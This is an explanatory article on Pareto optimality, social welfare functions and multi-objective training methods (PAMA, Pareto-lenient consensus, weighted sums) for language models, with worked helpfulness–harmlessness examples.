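# Pareto Optimality and Social Welfare in Policies Trained on Several Objectives

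## What do Pareto optimality and social welfare mean for a learned policy?

Pareto optimality is a minimal standard for choosing among options that differ on several measures. An option meets the standard if no available option is better on one measure without being worse on another. Economists devised it to judge how well an economy serves different people, and mathematicians later applied it to design problems with conflicting goals, such as making a machine both light and strong. Usually many options meet the standard, and Pareto optimality does not rank them. A social welfare function ranks every option by combining its measures into one number.

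Both ideas are useful in machine learning because developers rarely want only one thing from a system. The makers of a chat assistant want answers that help the user and do no harm. A public service may want one assistant for citizens who disagree about what a good answer is. Training still produces a single model, and that model makes some trade-off between the competing aims, whether or not anyone chose it.

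### From a policy to its value vector

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps each situation to an action. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. A language model's policy is normally random, since the same prompt can produce different responses. An objective is any quantity the developer wants to increase, and a reward is a number that scores one action on one objective, so each action gets one reward per objective. Averaging each reward over the prompts and the policy's randomness gives the policy's value vector, which lists the expected reward for each objective.

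Longer tasks, in which one action changes the situation for the next, need a small extension. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define each entry of the value vector as the expected sum of all rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less. A single response to a single prompt is the simplest case, and most of the difficulties already show up there. Suppose that a model has four possible responses to a prompt, with these rewards:

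| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 4.5 |

A policy that always gives the same response has that response's scores as its value vector. A policy that chooses among responses at random has the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of each response. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time therefore has the value vector (6, 4), although no single response has those scores.

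The attainable set contains every value vector that some available policy achieves. If the model can choose its response at random, with any probabilities, the attainable set here is the filled triangle with corners A, B and C. D doesn't enlarge the triangle, because a policy that gives A with probability 3/8 and C with probability 5/8 has the same scores as D, (5, 4.5). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, for tasks with finitely many situations and actions, the value vectors of all random policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents or holes. If policies can't use randomness, the attainable set contains only separate points.

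Whether random policies are available is partly an ethical question. Roijers and colleagues mention clinical treatment, where flipping a coin over a patient's care may be inappropriate. This objection is weaker for a language model, because the value vector also averages over prompts. A model that answers like A on half of a large set of similar prompts and like C on the rest gets (6, 4) without choosing at random.

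### Dominance and the Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D, since 6 is more than 5 and 5 is more than 4.5. No response dominates A, which has the highest helpfulness score, or C, which has the highest harmlessness score. No response dominates B either, because A scores lower on harmlessness and C scores lower on helpfulness. So A, B and C are undominated among the four responses, and dominance can't determine which of them is best. A single objective orders any two policies, but many pairs have no order when there are two or more objectives.

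A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, so whether it is optimal depends on which policies are available. Once random policies count, B must be compared with mixtures of A and C as well as with A and C themselves. No mixture dominates B, because the even mixture, which matches B's helpfulness of 6, has a harmlessness of only 4. If B had scored (6, 3.5), neither A nor C would have dominated it, but the even mixture would have.

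The same arithmetic shows that mixing two Pareto-optimal policies can produce a dominated one. The even mixture of A and C, at (6, 4), is worse than B on harmlessness and no better on helpfulness. Roijers and colleagues accordingly advise mixing only policies that are neighbours on the outer edge of the attainable set. In the example that leaves mixtures of A with B and mixtures of B with C. Their value vectors make up two line segments, one from A to B and one from B to C, and these segments are the Pareto front: the set of value vectors that Pareto-optimal policies achieve. (Usage varies. Qiu and colleagues, like Roijers and colleagues, give the name to the policies rather than to their value vectors.)

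Some training methods guarantee only a weaker condition. A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no available policy is better on every objective at once. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the difference with five actions and two rewards, allowing no randomness. The action with rewards (0.8, 0.7) is Pareto optimal. The action with rewards (0.8, 0.2) is only weakly Pareto optimal, because the first action matches it on one reward and beats it on the other, but no action beats it on both. The other three actions, at (0.1, 0.1), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.2), meet neither condition. A developer who trained on the first reward alone could end up with either of the actions that score 0.8, because that reward doesn't reflect the 0.5 difference between them on the second.

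### Social welfare functions

Choosing among A, B and C takes a further judgement. Economists faced the same problem, and Abram Bergson introduced the social welfare function in 1938, which Paul Samuelson developed in 1947. In *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) reconstruct it by starting with any function that assigns a number to each way of allocating goods among people. They require the function to give two allocations the same number whenever every person is indifferent between them. The function then depends on the allocation only through the people's utilities, which are numbers that represent how each person ranks what he or she gets, so it can be written as W(U₁, …, Uₙ). If W also rises whenever one person's utility rises and nobody's falls, it never ranks a dominated allocation above the one that dominates it. Only the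 order of W's values is meaningful.

Infinitely many Pareto optima lie between an allocation that gives one person all the advantage and one that gives it all to another. Samuelson wrote that nobody can decide which is best without a definite social welfare function W. But he and Bergson left the shape of W open, and in Samuelson's words, "any possible opinion is admissible". Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the concept against its critics, but they still call it useless for policy decisions until the shape of W is specified.

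Putting a policy's values V₁, …, Vₙ in the place of the utilities gives a welfare function for policies. Three specific forms have had the most attention:

- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum, V₁ + … + Vₙ.
- The Nash rule maximises the product, V₁ × … × Vₙ, with all values positive.
- The egalitarian rule maximises the smallest of the values.

All three are power means. Reinforcement learning researchers call a function that turns a value vector into one number a "scalarization function". Applying the function to a value vector scores a policy on its average rewards. Applying it to each response separately and then averaging the scores can rank policies differently.

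Kenneth Arrow also used the term "social welfare function", in his 1951 work on collective choice, for what The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics describes as a related but not identical notion. Arrow's function takes any possible collection of individual rankings and returns a ranking for society. Bergson and Samuelson's function ranks outcomes for one fixed set of individual preferences, and that ranking is not constrained by how the function would rank them under different preferences.

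### Where a language model's rewards come from

Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so developers estimate rewards from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to score responses, and developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores. If there are several objectives, they can collect comparisons and fit a reward model for each one.

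Inferring reward scores from people's choices requires an assumption about how people choose, usually the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that a person prefers response y to response z depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))). The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when y's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2.

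A language model trained too hard to maximise a learned reward tends to produce odd responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore train the policy to maximise its expected reward minus a KL penalty, which is β times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the reference model is usually the language model before this stage of training. The best policy under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward.

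Under a KL penalty, a claim of Pareto optimality makes sense only if closeness to the reference model counts as an additional objective. Suppose that the reference model gives the four responses in the example equal probability, and that the developer rewards helpfulness alone. The trained model gives response A about 97.5% of the time with β = 1, but only about 37% with β = 10. For any positive β, it gives every response, including D, with nonzero probability. Its value vector therefore lies strictly inside the triangle, and some other policy does better on both objectives. That other policy has to be further from the reference model.

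### Qualities and parties

So far, the two objectives in the example have been qualities of a response, helpfulness and harmlessness. The same numbers could describe how satisfied two groups of users are, with group one loving response A and group two disliking it. The literature calls both "objectives." Dominance and the Pareto front are defined the same way for both, so the difference is easy to miss.

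Vilfredo Pareto's criterion was originally about people's satisfaction. *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013) traces it to an 1894 article in which Pareto set out to show that free competition serves society best. He called the satisfaction that a good gives a person "ophelimity", and expressed each person's ophelimity as a quantity of one reference good. For example, if meat trades for twice its weight in wheat, someone who consumes a kilogram of each has the equivalent of three kilograms of wheat. He then added these quantities up across people. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions are different kinds of thing and can't be added. Pareto revised the argument to consider whether each person gains or loses. If everybody gains, the collective certainly gains, but if some gain and others lose, there is no common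 unit for comparing their gains and losses.

By 1906 Pareto had a general definition. Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, quotes him as saying that the members of a group enjoy maximum ophelimity when any small move away from their position pleases some of them and displeases others. Pareto considered only very small moves, whereas the modern definition compares a position with every available alternative. The criterion reached engineering indirectly. In 1951 Tjalling Koopmans defined "efficient" combinations of outputs in the theory of production, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker extended the idea to maximising several functions at once, in both cases without mentioning Pareto. The earliest articles Ehrgott could find in optimisation journals that use Pareto's name date from 1970, by which time the criterion could be applied to quantities of any kind.

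Real problems often involve both qualities and parties. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that should cut both travel time and pollution, directed by a committee whose members want different things. Travel time and pollution are the qualities, and the parties are the committee members, who each care about both qualities to a different degree.

The result of a Pareto test can depend a good deal on whether it compares qualities or parties. Suppose two parties judge the same four responses, scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. The first weighs the two qualities equally, and the second gives helpfulness a weight of 0.4 and harmlessness 0.6. The parties' satisfactions are then (6, 5.2) for A, (5.5, 5.4) for B, (4, 4.4) for C and (4.75, 4.7) for D. No response dominates C on the two qualities, but C is the worst of the four for both parties, because neither cares enough about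 harmlessness to accept so large a loss of helpfulness. If every party prefers more of each quality, a response that is dominated on the qualities is also dominated for the parties. For example, B beats D on both qualities, so every such party prefers B to D. A policy that is Pareto optimal for the parties is then also Pareto optimal for the qualities, but many policies that are Pareto optimal for the qualities may serve no party well.

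Welfare economics was developed for parties with preferences, and applying it to qualities such as helpfulness takes several assumptions. The mildest concerns dominance. Between people, dominance amounts to unanimity, at least in the sense that nobody objects to the change. Boadway and Bruce (1984) class the principle that society should follow unanimous preference as a weak value judgement, meaning a broadly accepted one. They say the same of "individualism", the view that households' own preferences should count. Helpfulness has no preferences, so the argument for qualities has to be that more of each is always better, other things equal. Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of a natural exception, and they are probably right about true helpfulness. Exceptions are easier to find for a learned score. If a reward model also gives points for length, a long-winded answer can dominate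 a concise one even when every reader would prefer the concise one.

A welfare function such as the sum only makes sense if a point on one objective is worth a point on another. Doubling every harmlessness score in the example leaves every dominance relation unchanged, but it raises A's sum from 12 to 14 and B's from 11 to 16, so B overtakes A. The product and the minimum depend on where zero is set on each scale. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score raises A's product from 20 to 50 and B's from 30 to 48, which reverses their order. Adding 5 instead reverses their order by minimum, with A at 7 and B at 6.

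Bergson and Samuelson had an answer to this problem for people's utilities. As Fleurbaey and Mongin explain, when the units of utility change, W changes shape so that every decision stays the same. A developer who fixes the formula in advance can't make that adjustment and has to defend the units instead. The Bradley–Terry model helps little here. It uses only differences between rewards, so the zero of each reward is arbitrary, and it sets the scale by how consistently people choose. If raters agree more about harm than about helpfulness, harmlessness scores will be more spread out, even if nobody thinks harmlessness is more important. Rewards learned from two groups of people have the same problem.

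The three rules above treat all entries in the list alike. When each entry belongs to a person, this expresses the principle that nobody counts for more than anybody else. The lowest entry can also have a special claim, because somebody is living with it. A low score for an objective such as harmlessness doesn't belong to any person in this way, although people may suffer from the harm. Some researchers do assume fairness between objectives, so that narrowing the gap between two values while keeping their total the same counts as an improvement. Roijers and colleagues call this a strong assumption that applies less broadly than Pareto optimality.

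When the entries in the list are qualities rather than people, the developer also chooses how many there are. Splitting harmlessness into two entries with identical scores, such as harm to the user and harm to others, gives it double weight in the sum, so B overtakes A, just as it does when the harmlessness scores are doubled. Explicit weights can undo the effect of the split, but the developer then has to decide how much harmlessness matters relative to helpfulness, and the comparisons that trained the two reward models don't determine that.

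## Why is Pareto optimality the target, and how much does it settle?

A developer who can't defend any particular welfare function may still be sure that more of one objective is better, as long as the others don't fall. A welfare function W fits this view if it is strictly increasing, meaning that W(u) > W(v) whenever the value vector u dominates v. This property is enough to justify the Pareto front as a target.

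Every policy that maximises a strictly increasing W is Pareto optimal. To see why, suppose that a policy with value vector v maximises W, but an available policy with value vector u dominates it. Then W(u) is greater than W(v), so the first policy didn't maximise W after all.

The utilitarian sum is strictly increasing in each value, and so is the Nash product when all values are positive. The egalitarian minimum is not, because raising the higher of two values leaves it unchanged. It is 5 for both (5, 5) and (5, 9), so maximising it guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. Leximin guarantees Pareto optimality because it breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest values, and so on.

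Conversely, every Pareto-optimal value vector v maximises some strictly increasing function W. To construct W, take any strictly increasing function s whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1. Let W(u) be s(u) + 1 if u is at least as good as v on every objective, and s(u) otherwise. W is strictly increasing because if u dominates u′, then s(u) is greater than s(u′), and u meets the condition for adding 1 whenever u′ does. Since v meets the condition, W(v) is above 1. Any other attainable vector that met it would dominate v, which is impossible because v is Pareto optimal, so W is below 1 for all the others.

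A welfare function with a sudden bonus built around one policy is contrived. Roijers and colleagues point to a smoother alternative, the Tchebycheff function. It measures how far a policy falls short of an optimistic reference point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and penalises the largest weighted shortfall. A tiny penalty on the total shortfall makes the function strictly increasing. In the example with responses A (10, 2), B (6, 5), C (2, 6) and D (5, 4.5), the best attainable scores are 10 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness. B falls short of them by 4 and 1. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 turn both shortfalls into 0.8, and every other policy has a larger maximum weighted shortfall, so the function ranks B highest. Different weights select different points on the front.

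The best policy under any strictly increasing welfare function W is therefore on the front, but where it lies depends on W. A developer who knows only that W is strictly increasing can discard every policy off the front, but can't safely discard any value vector on it. Roijers and colleagues contrast this "utility-based" argument with an "axiomatic" approach, which assumes that the front is the solution. With the utility-based argument, a developer can tell when the front is the wrong set of candidates. If W has to be a weighted sum, part of the front is sometimes enough, depending on the shape of the attainable set. If more of an objective isn't always better, the front may leave out the best policy.

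### Comparing like with like

Dominance compares policies on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so it doesn't require an exchange rate between them and, unlike the sum, doesn't depend on their units. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the same policies on the front. This is useful for rewards learned with the Bradley–Terry model, which have no natural zero or common scale.

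Other changes of scale can matter, because a value vector contains averages. Suppose a developer cubes every helpfulness reward in the example. The four responses keep their order on helpfulness, and B's score becomes 216. But a policy that gives A about 21% of the time and C otherwise now also has an average helpfulness of 216, and its average harmlessness is about 5.16, so it dominates B. Once policies can mix responses, Pareto optimality requires the sizes of the differences within each objective to be meaningful, though it still requires no comparison between objectives.

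Another attraction is that people can wait to choose a trade-off until they have real options to compare. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a new train line that would make a transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. A planner who can't put a number on the view might still be able to choose between actual plans. Setting weights in advance means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which is often harder. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, raise the same objection for language models, asking what a preference for "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean.

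### One policy or the whole front?

A developer who aims for Pareto optimality can train a single Pareto-optimal policy or a set of policies that covers the Pareto front. Only the set leaves the trade-off between objectives open. A single policy has one value vector, and whoever designed the training has determined it, deliberately or not.

A set of policies covers the front if, for every available policy, the set contains one that dominates it or has the same value vector. Roijers and colleagues describe a city that buys pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Replanning the transport system every day may take too much computation. The city can instead compute a set of plans once and pick the best one each morning. If nobody can state a price, officials can inspect the plans and choose one directly.

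One way to move along the front is to maximise a primary objective while requiring every other objective to reach a threshold, as Agnihotri and colleagues do. If we require a harmlessness of at least 4 in the running example, the most helpful policy mixes A and B and has the value vector (7.33, 4). Raising the threshold to 5 gives B. A threshold of 2 or less has no effect, and no policy can meet a threshold above 6. A threshold is probably easier to explain to a user than a weight, but the developer has to know roughly which levels are attainable. Agnihotri and colleagues set their thresholds on how often people would prefer the policy's responses to those of a comparison policy, so they don't need a separate reward model.

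Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, review other ways to let people choose after training. "Rewarded soups" fine-tunes a separate copy of a language model for each objective, then averages the copies' parameters in the proportions a user wants. Another system learns a set of Pareto-optimal policies and monitors its user's reactions. If the user seems displeased, it apologises, revises its estimate of what the user wants and switches to another policy.

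Choosing a policy from the Pareto front is harder when that one policy has to serve many people. Vamplew and colleagues suggest consultation or a vote, but they note that this takes time and introduces the known problems of voting systems. In this case, covering the front only postpones the choice of a welfare criterion.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) makes a more general argument for waiting until after training to apply preferences. In its main model, a system learns to predict whether an event will happen, and people act on its predictions. If training weights errors by how much they matter to one user, the system may stop learning distinctions that other users need, and nothing done afterwards can recover them. Under certain conditions, training without preferences and applying them later is at least as good for every user who maximises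 expected utility. One condition is that weighting the errors makes extra information less valuable in training. Gans shows that this condition can fail for a common form of weighting, so developers have to check it.

However, Gans finds that building preferences into training can serve users better when they struggle to turn predictions into good decisions. His model concerns predictions about yes-or-no events, so it offers only rough guidance for language models. It suggests that a set of policies is most useful when users differ or are likely to change their minds, and that a single policy may be better when choosing is a burden.

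### PAMA

The usual way to train a single policy is to maximise a weighted sum of the objectives. Some methods avoid fixed weights by looking for changes to the model that improve every objective at once. They do this using each objective's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that objective fastest.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed in 2009, gives each objective's gradient a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step it chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the shortest combination is zero, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, a small enough step along it improves every objective. The calculation takes a lot of computation for a language model, because each gradient has billions of entries.

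He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, propose a cheaper method called PAMA, which replaces each gradient with a single number:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and a separate reward model for each objective scores the answers.
2. For each objective, PAMA computes the answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than expected. It sets negative advantages to zero.
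3. It chooses non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that bring the weighted average of the advantages as close to zero as possible.
4. It changes the model to make the answer more likely, in proportion to that average.

In the third step, the weighted average closest to zero is the smallest advantage, since no advantage is negative after the second step. Applied answer by answer, PAMA therefore reinforces an answer only if it did better than expected on every objective. Advantages of 3 and 1 count as 1, while advantages of 3 and −1 count as 0. The developer doesn't have to name a welfare function, but the rule still implies a trade-off between objectives. That trade-off depends on the units of the rewards, because doubling one reward can change which advantage is smallest.

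He and Maghsudi first trained GPT-2, a small language model with 125 million parameters, to write long and positive film reviews. PAMA dominated both alternatives in this experiment, scoring 2.32 for sentiment and 1.42 for length. Training on a fixed weighted sum scored 1.62 and 1.23, and a less compute-intensive variant of multiple-gradient descent scored 1.47 and 1.19.

It did not dominate them on the largest model, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, where the objectives were harmlessness and length:

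| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |
| Weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| Multiple-gradient descent variant | −0.28 | 9.08 |

The methods rank in opposite orders on the two objectives, so none dominates another. A length score of 1 stands for 140 characters, so PAMA's answers averaged about 440 characters and the gradient method's about 1,270. He and Maghsudi call PAMA's result a favourable trade-off, which is a judgement about how much length matters. Many people would agree with it, since few users want the longest possible answer. The experiment used only one random seed, so chance may account for part of the difference.

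### Pareto stationary points

He and Maghsudi prove, under assumptions about smoothness and step size, that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, where some non-negative weights that sum to 1 make the weighted gradients cancel out. The proof leaves out the averaging over prompts and answers. Weights that cancel the gradients for one answer may not cancel them for another, so the guarantee probably does not cover training on a whole data set.

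Even if a method reaches a Pareto stationary point, that point might not be a Pareto optimum, although every Pareto optimum is stationary when the objectives are smooth and the parameters are unconstrained. With a single objective, for example, a stationary point is any point where the gradient is zero, which can be a minimum as well as a maximum.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose a simple model has one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Raising a response's score changes the expected reward at a rate of p × (r − m), where p is the response's probability, r is its reward and m is the model's average reward. If the model gives D almost every time, p is close to zero for A, B and C, and r is close to m for D. Both objectives then have gradients close to zero, so training can stay near D for a long time even though B is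 better on both.

If each objective were a concave function of the parameters, meaning that its graph never curved upwards, a stationary point would be at least weakly Pareto optimal. Expected reward is concave in the response probabilities because it is an average. But training changes a network's parameters, and the probabilities depend on those in a complicated way, so expected reward may not be concave in the parameters.

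A Pareto stationary point doesn't have to balance the objectives, although He and Maghsudi also describe it as "a balanced trade-off among competing objectives". The definition requires only that the weighted gradients cancel for some choice of weights. If a model is trained on helpfulness alone until no change to its parameters makes it more helpful, its helpfulness gradient is zero. The weighted gradients then cancel with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, so the model is Pareto stationary even though nobody tried to make it harmless. In the example, a policy that always gives A, at (10, 2), is Pareto stationary, and so is one that always gives B.

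### Pareto-lenient consensus

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that methods like PAMA can get stuck at poor stationary points because reaching a better one would require letting some objective get worse for a while. Their method, Pareto-lenient consensus (PLC), allows such losses if the other objectives gain enough.

PLC computes an advantage on each objective for every token, the short piece of text a language model produces at each step. When an objective has a negative advantage, PLC adds up the weighted advantages of the other objectives. If this total is positive, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the total grows. It then sums the adjusted advantages, using preference weights supplied by the user, and trains the model on the result.

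If a token's advantages on two equally weighted objectives are +1 and −2, the ordinary weighted sum is −0.5, so training would make the token less likely. With the setting Tan and colleagues list for their experiments, PLC shrinks the −2 to about −0.48. The sum becomes about +0.26, and training makes the token more likely, even though one objective loses twice as much as the other gains.

PLC still relies on a welfare function, the weighted sum of the objectives, which Tan and colleagues call their "underlying utilitarian objective". The leniency is meant to be a better way of reaching a high sum, and it should fade as training settles. Their proof that PLC escapes poor stationary points has a gap. They assume that the weighted sum curves upwards in the direction that the gaining objectives favour, which amounts to assuming that a better point is nearby.

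Their definition of a trap is also too broad. It covers any stationary point from which the other objectives could gain substantially at the expense of one. That is an ordinary trade-off between conflicting objectives, and it exists at many genuine Pareto optima.

The experimental results are better than the theory. Tan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to grade answers to 500 prompts on a scale of 0 to 10. PLC scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for a method based on multiple-gradient descent and 4.03 and 8.33 for rewarded soups. PLC also beat both methods on both learned rewards.

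A separate test varied how sharply the leniency responds to the others' gains. For humour and helpfulness, the combined reward was 2.72 at a setting of 0.05, fell to 1.66 at 0.5 and rose again to 2.38 at 1. This uneven pattern suggests that chance considerably affects the scores.

### An incomplete ranking

A Pareto-optimal policy isn't always better than a dominated one. In the example, B dominates D and nothing dominates A. But D is better than A by the egalitarian minimum, because D's lower score is 4.5 and A's is 2. D also has the higher Nash product, 22.5 to 20. A developer who moved from D to A because A is on the Pareto front would reduce welfare by both measures.

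Defenders of the target can reply that D is still never the best choice. Anyone who prefers D to A on these grounds should prefer B to D, since B has a minimum of 5 and a product of 30. This is a good answer when B is available. It helps less in practice, because a training run may produce models like A and D but not B, and dominance can't decide between A and D.

Adding objectives makes dominance rarer. If two policies have independent random values, the probability that one dominates the other is 1/2 with two objectives, 1/4 with three and 1/512 with ten. More policies are therefore undominated. Consider 1,000 such policies with no mixing between them, sorted from best to worst on the first of two objectives. The policy in position k is undominated only if it has the highest second value among the first k, which happens with probability 1/k. Adding up 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000 gives about 7.5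 undominated policies on average. The same reasoning gives about 29 with three objectives, 76 with four and 765 with ten.

These numbers matter because realistic lists of objectives can be long. Vamplew and colleagues mention a psychological theory of basic human values that would require ten objectives, and treating every stakeholder as an objective could require many more. They say most existing methods are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use two to four.

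Real objectives aren't independent, though. The front is smaller when they tend to rise together, as accuracy and helpfulness often do, and even larger when they conflict. A large front isn't necessarily a fault in the criterion, since it may correctly reflect how much people disagree, but it leaves nearly all of the decision to something else.

### Unanimity and individual rights

When the objectives are people's preferences, Pareto optimality rules out an option if everyone prefers another available one. Amartya Sen showed in 1970, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, that this requirement can conflict with even a small amount of personal freedom, although it seems hard to object to.

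His example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose the other man to it. The other man, who is less prudish, most wants the prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of the prude having to. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book himself. If the choice is between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, the prude decides, and nobody reads it. If the choice is between the other man reading it and nobody reading it, the other man decides, and he reads it. But both men would rather have the prude read it than the other man. Every option therefore loses to another one, and no option satisfies both the men's rights and their unanimous preference.

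The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. One response is to ignore preferences about other people's private choices. For a language model, this would mean judging each party's satisfaction only by the answers it receives. One group's wish that another group's questions go unanswered would then not count.

The philosopher Robert Nozick instead treated rights as limits on the available options. For policies, this means removing those that violate anybody's rights and looking for Pareto optima among the rest. Roijers and colleagues describe a way to do this in multi-objective reinforcement learning, using constraints that take priority over all objectives, so that a policy that breaks one is worse than any policy that meets them all. The acknowledged drawback is that the constraints may rule out an option that everybody prefers. Nozick's approach is probably the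 most practical of the replies, but it requires a list of rights that Pareto optimality can't provide. Unanimity is also less persuasive when people agree only because they hold conflicting beliefs about the facts.

### Errors in the learned objectives

Everything so far assumes that the value vectors are correct. In practice developers compare learned scores, and a policy that dominates on those may not dominate on what people want. Tan and colleagues' results show how much the choice of measure can matter. Besides PLC, they trained two models on one objective each, which appear here by their scores:

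| Model | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Helpfulness grade | Harmlessness grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 1.93 | 0.18 | 5.71 | 9.28 |
| Single-objective, high helpfulness reward | 1.91 | −1.23 | 5.79 | 8.47 |
| Single-objective, high harmlessness reward | −0.35 | 1.12 | 3.57 | 8.71 |

On the learned rewards, PLC dominates the model with the high helpfulness reward but not the one with the high harmlessness reward. On the grades from DeepSeek-V3.2, PLC dominates the high-harmlessness model but not the high-helpfulness one. Some of these gaps are tiny, and the difference between 5.71 and 5.79 could easily be due to chance. The mismatch between the two measures of harmlessness is harder to attribute to chance, since the high-harmlessness model has by far the highest harmlessness reward of the three, but PLC has a clearly higher harmlessness grade.

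Tan and colleagues also compare their PLC model's answers with the untrained model's. Asked whether to skip paying a ticket, the untrained model gave a short answer that skipping payment isn't a good idea. The PLC model replied, "Yes, ticket costs are a common form of unfair or unnecessary taxation", and then recommended paying all fees required by law. The paper presents this as a sign that the PLC model gives constructive advice, but most readers would probably prefer the untrained model's answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the field has no accepted way to tell whether a model has reached the intended front or merely overfitted its reward models.

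Searching for undominated policies can also select for measurement errors. Suppose that 1,000 policies are equally good on two objectives and their measured scores differ only because of independent errors. On average, about 7.5 of them will look undominated, and each of the others will look worse on both objectives than at least one of these. A single reward model trained on everybody's pooled comparisons can also favour a response over one that everybody prefers. Training a separate reward model for each party avoids this second problem but doesn't remove the measurement errors.

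Any welfare function calculated from the same scores has the same errors, so those errors are not a reason to prefer a sum or a minimum to dominance. Dominance is easier to protect in one respect. If a developer knows that no value is wrong by more than some amount e, then a lead of more than 2e on every objective guarantees real dominance. B's smaller lead over D is 0.5, so B really is better on both objectives if every error is below 0.25. A trustworthy e is hard to find, because training pushes a model towards the kinds of answers its reward models overrate.

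## Can every Pareto-optimal policy be found by maximising a weighted sum?

A weighted sum combines several rewards into one by giving each objective a fixed non-negative weight, and any ordinary reinforcement learning method can maximise the result. If policies can be random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, even the policy that makes the lowest score on any objective as high as possible. But the developer still has to find the right weights, and several policies may tie for the best weighted sum.

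### Weights in the running example

Suppose that helpfulness has weight w, between 0 and 1, and harmlessness has weight 1 − w. The four responses A (10, 2), B (6, 5), C (2, 6) and D (5, 4.5) then have these weighted sums:

| Response | Weighted sum | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 8w | w is above 3/7 |
| B | 5 + w | w is between 1/5 and 3/7 |
| C | 6 − 4w | w is below 1/5 |
| D | 4.5 + 0.5w | never |

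A mixture's weighted sum is the average of its responses' weighted sums, so a mixture can at most equal the best single response, and it does so only if all its responses tie for best. At w = 3/7, A, B and every mixture of the two tie at about 5.43. At w = 1/5, B, C and all their mixtures tie at 5.2. These ties cover both segments of the Pareto front, so every point on it maximises the weighted sum for some w.

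One of these points is (5.2, 5.2), which the model reaches by giving B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. This mixture is the best policy by the egalitarian minimum, because a policy with more than 5.2 on both objectives would have a weighted sum above 5.2 at w = 1/5, and no policy does. The mixture maximises the weighted sum only at w = 1/5, because B and C don't tie at any other weight.

### Why the attainable set is convex

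The example works because the attainable set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. With a single response per prompt, a model can reach any point on that line by mixing responses. In a longer task, it can toss a coin at the start to choose which policy to follow throughout, but it has to remember the result. Reinforcement learning usually trains stationary policies, which choose each action from the current situation alone.

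Averaging the action probabilities of two stationary policies doesn't generally average their value vectors. Suppose one assistant always asks a clarifying question and then gives a detailed answer. Another always answers immediately, but would give a brief answer if it had asked a question. If a coin toss decides which assistant handles each conversation, half of the conversations contain a question and a detailed answer, and the other half contain an immediate answer. If their action probabilities are averaged instead, a quarter of the conversations contain a question followed by a brief answer, which neither assistant ever produces.

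The solution is to average the policies' occupancy measures. An occupancy measure gives the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's value vector is proportional to the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares, so averaging two occupancy measures also averages the value vectors.

The average of two occupancy measures always belongs to some stationary policy. The only constraints on the shares are linear equations, which make the time spent in each situation match the rate at which the policy arrives there, and the average of two solutions also satisfies them. Dividing each action's share by the total for its situation gives the policy. In the example, only the first assistant reaches the point after a question, so the combined policy asks a question half the time and, after asking, always gives a detailed answer.

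Kallenberg proved in 1983 that the set of occupancy measures is convex. Even so, researchers believed for more than a decade that the attainable set of stationary policies is not convex, and that weighted sums therefore miss some Pareto-optimal policies. Lu, Herman and Yu corrected this belief in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* (2023) and traced it to several works, including the survey by Roijers and colleagues.

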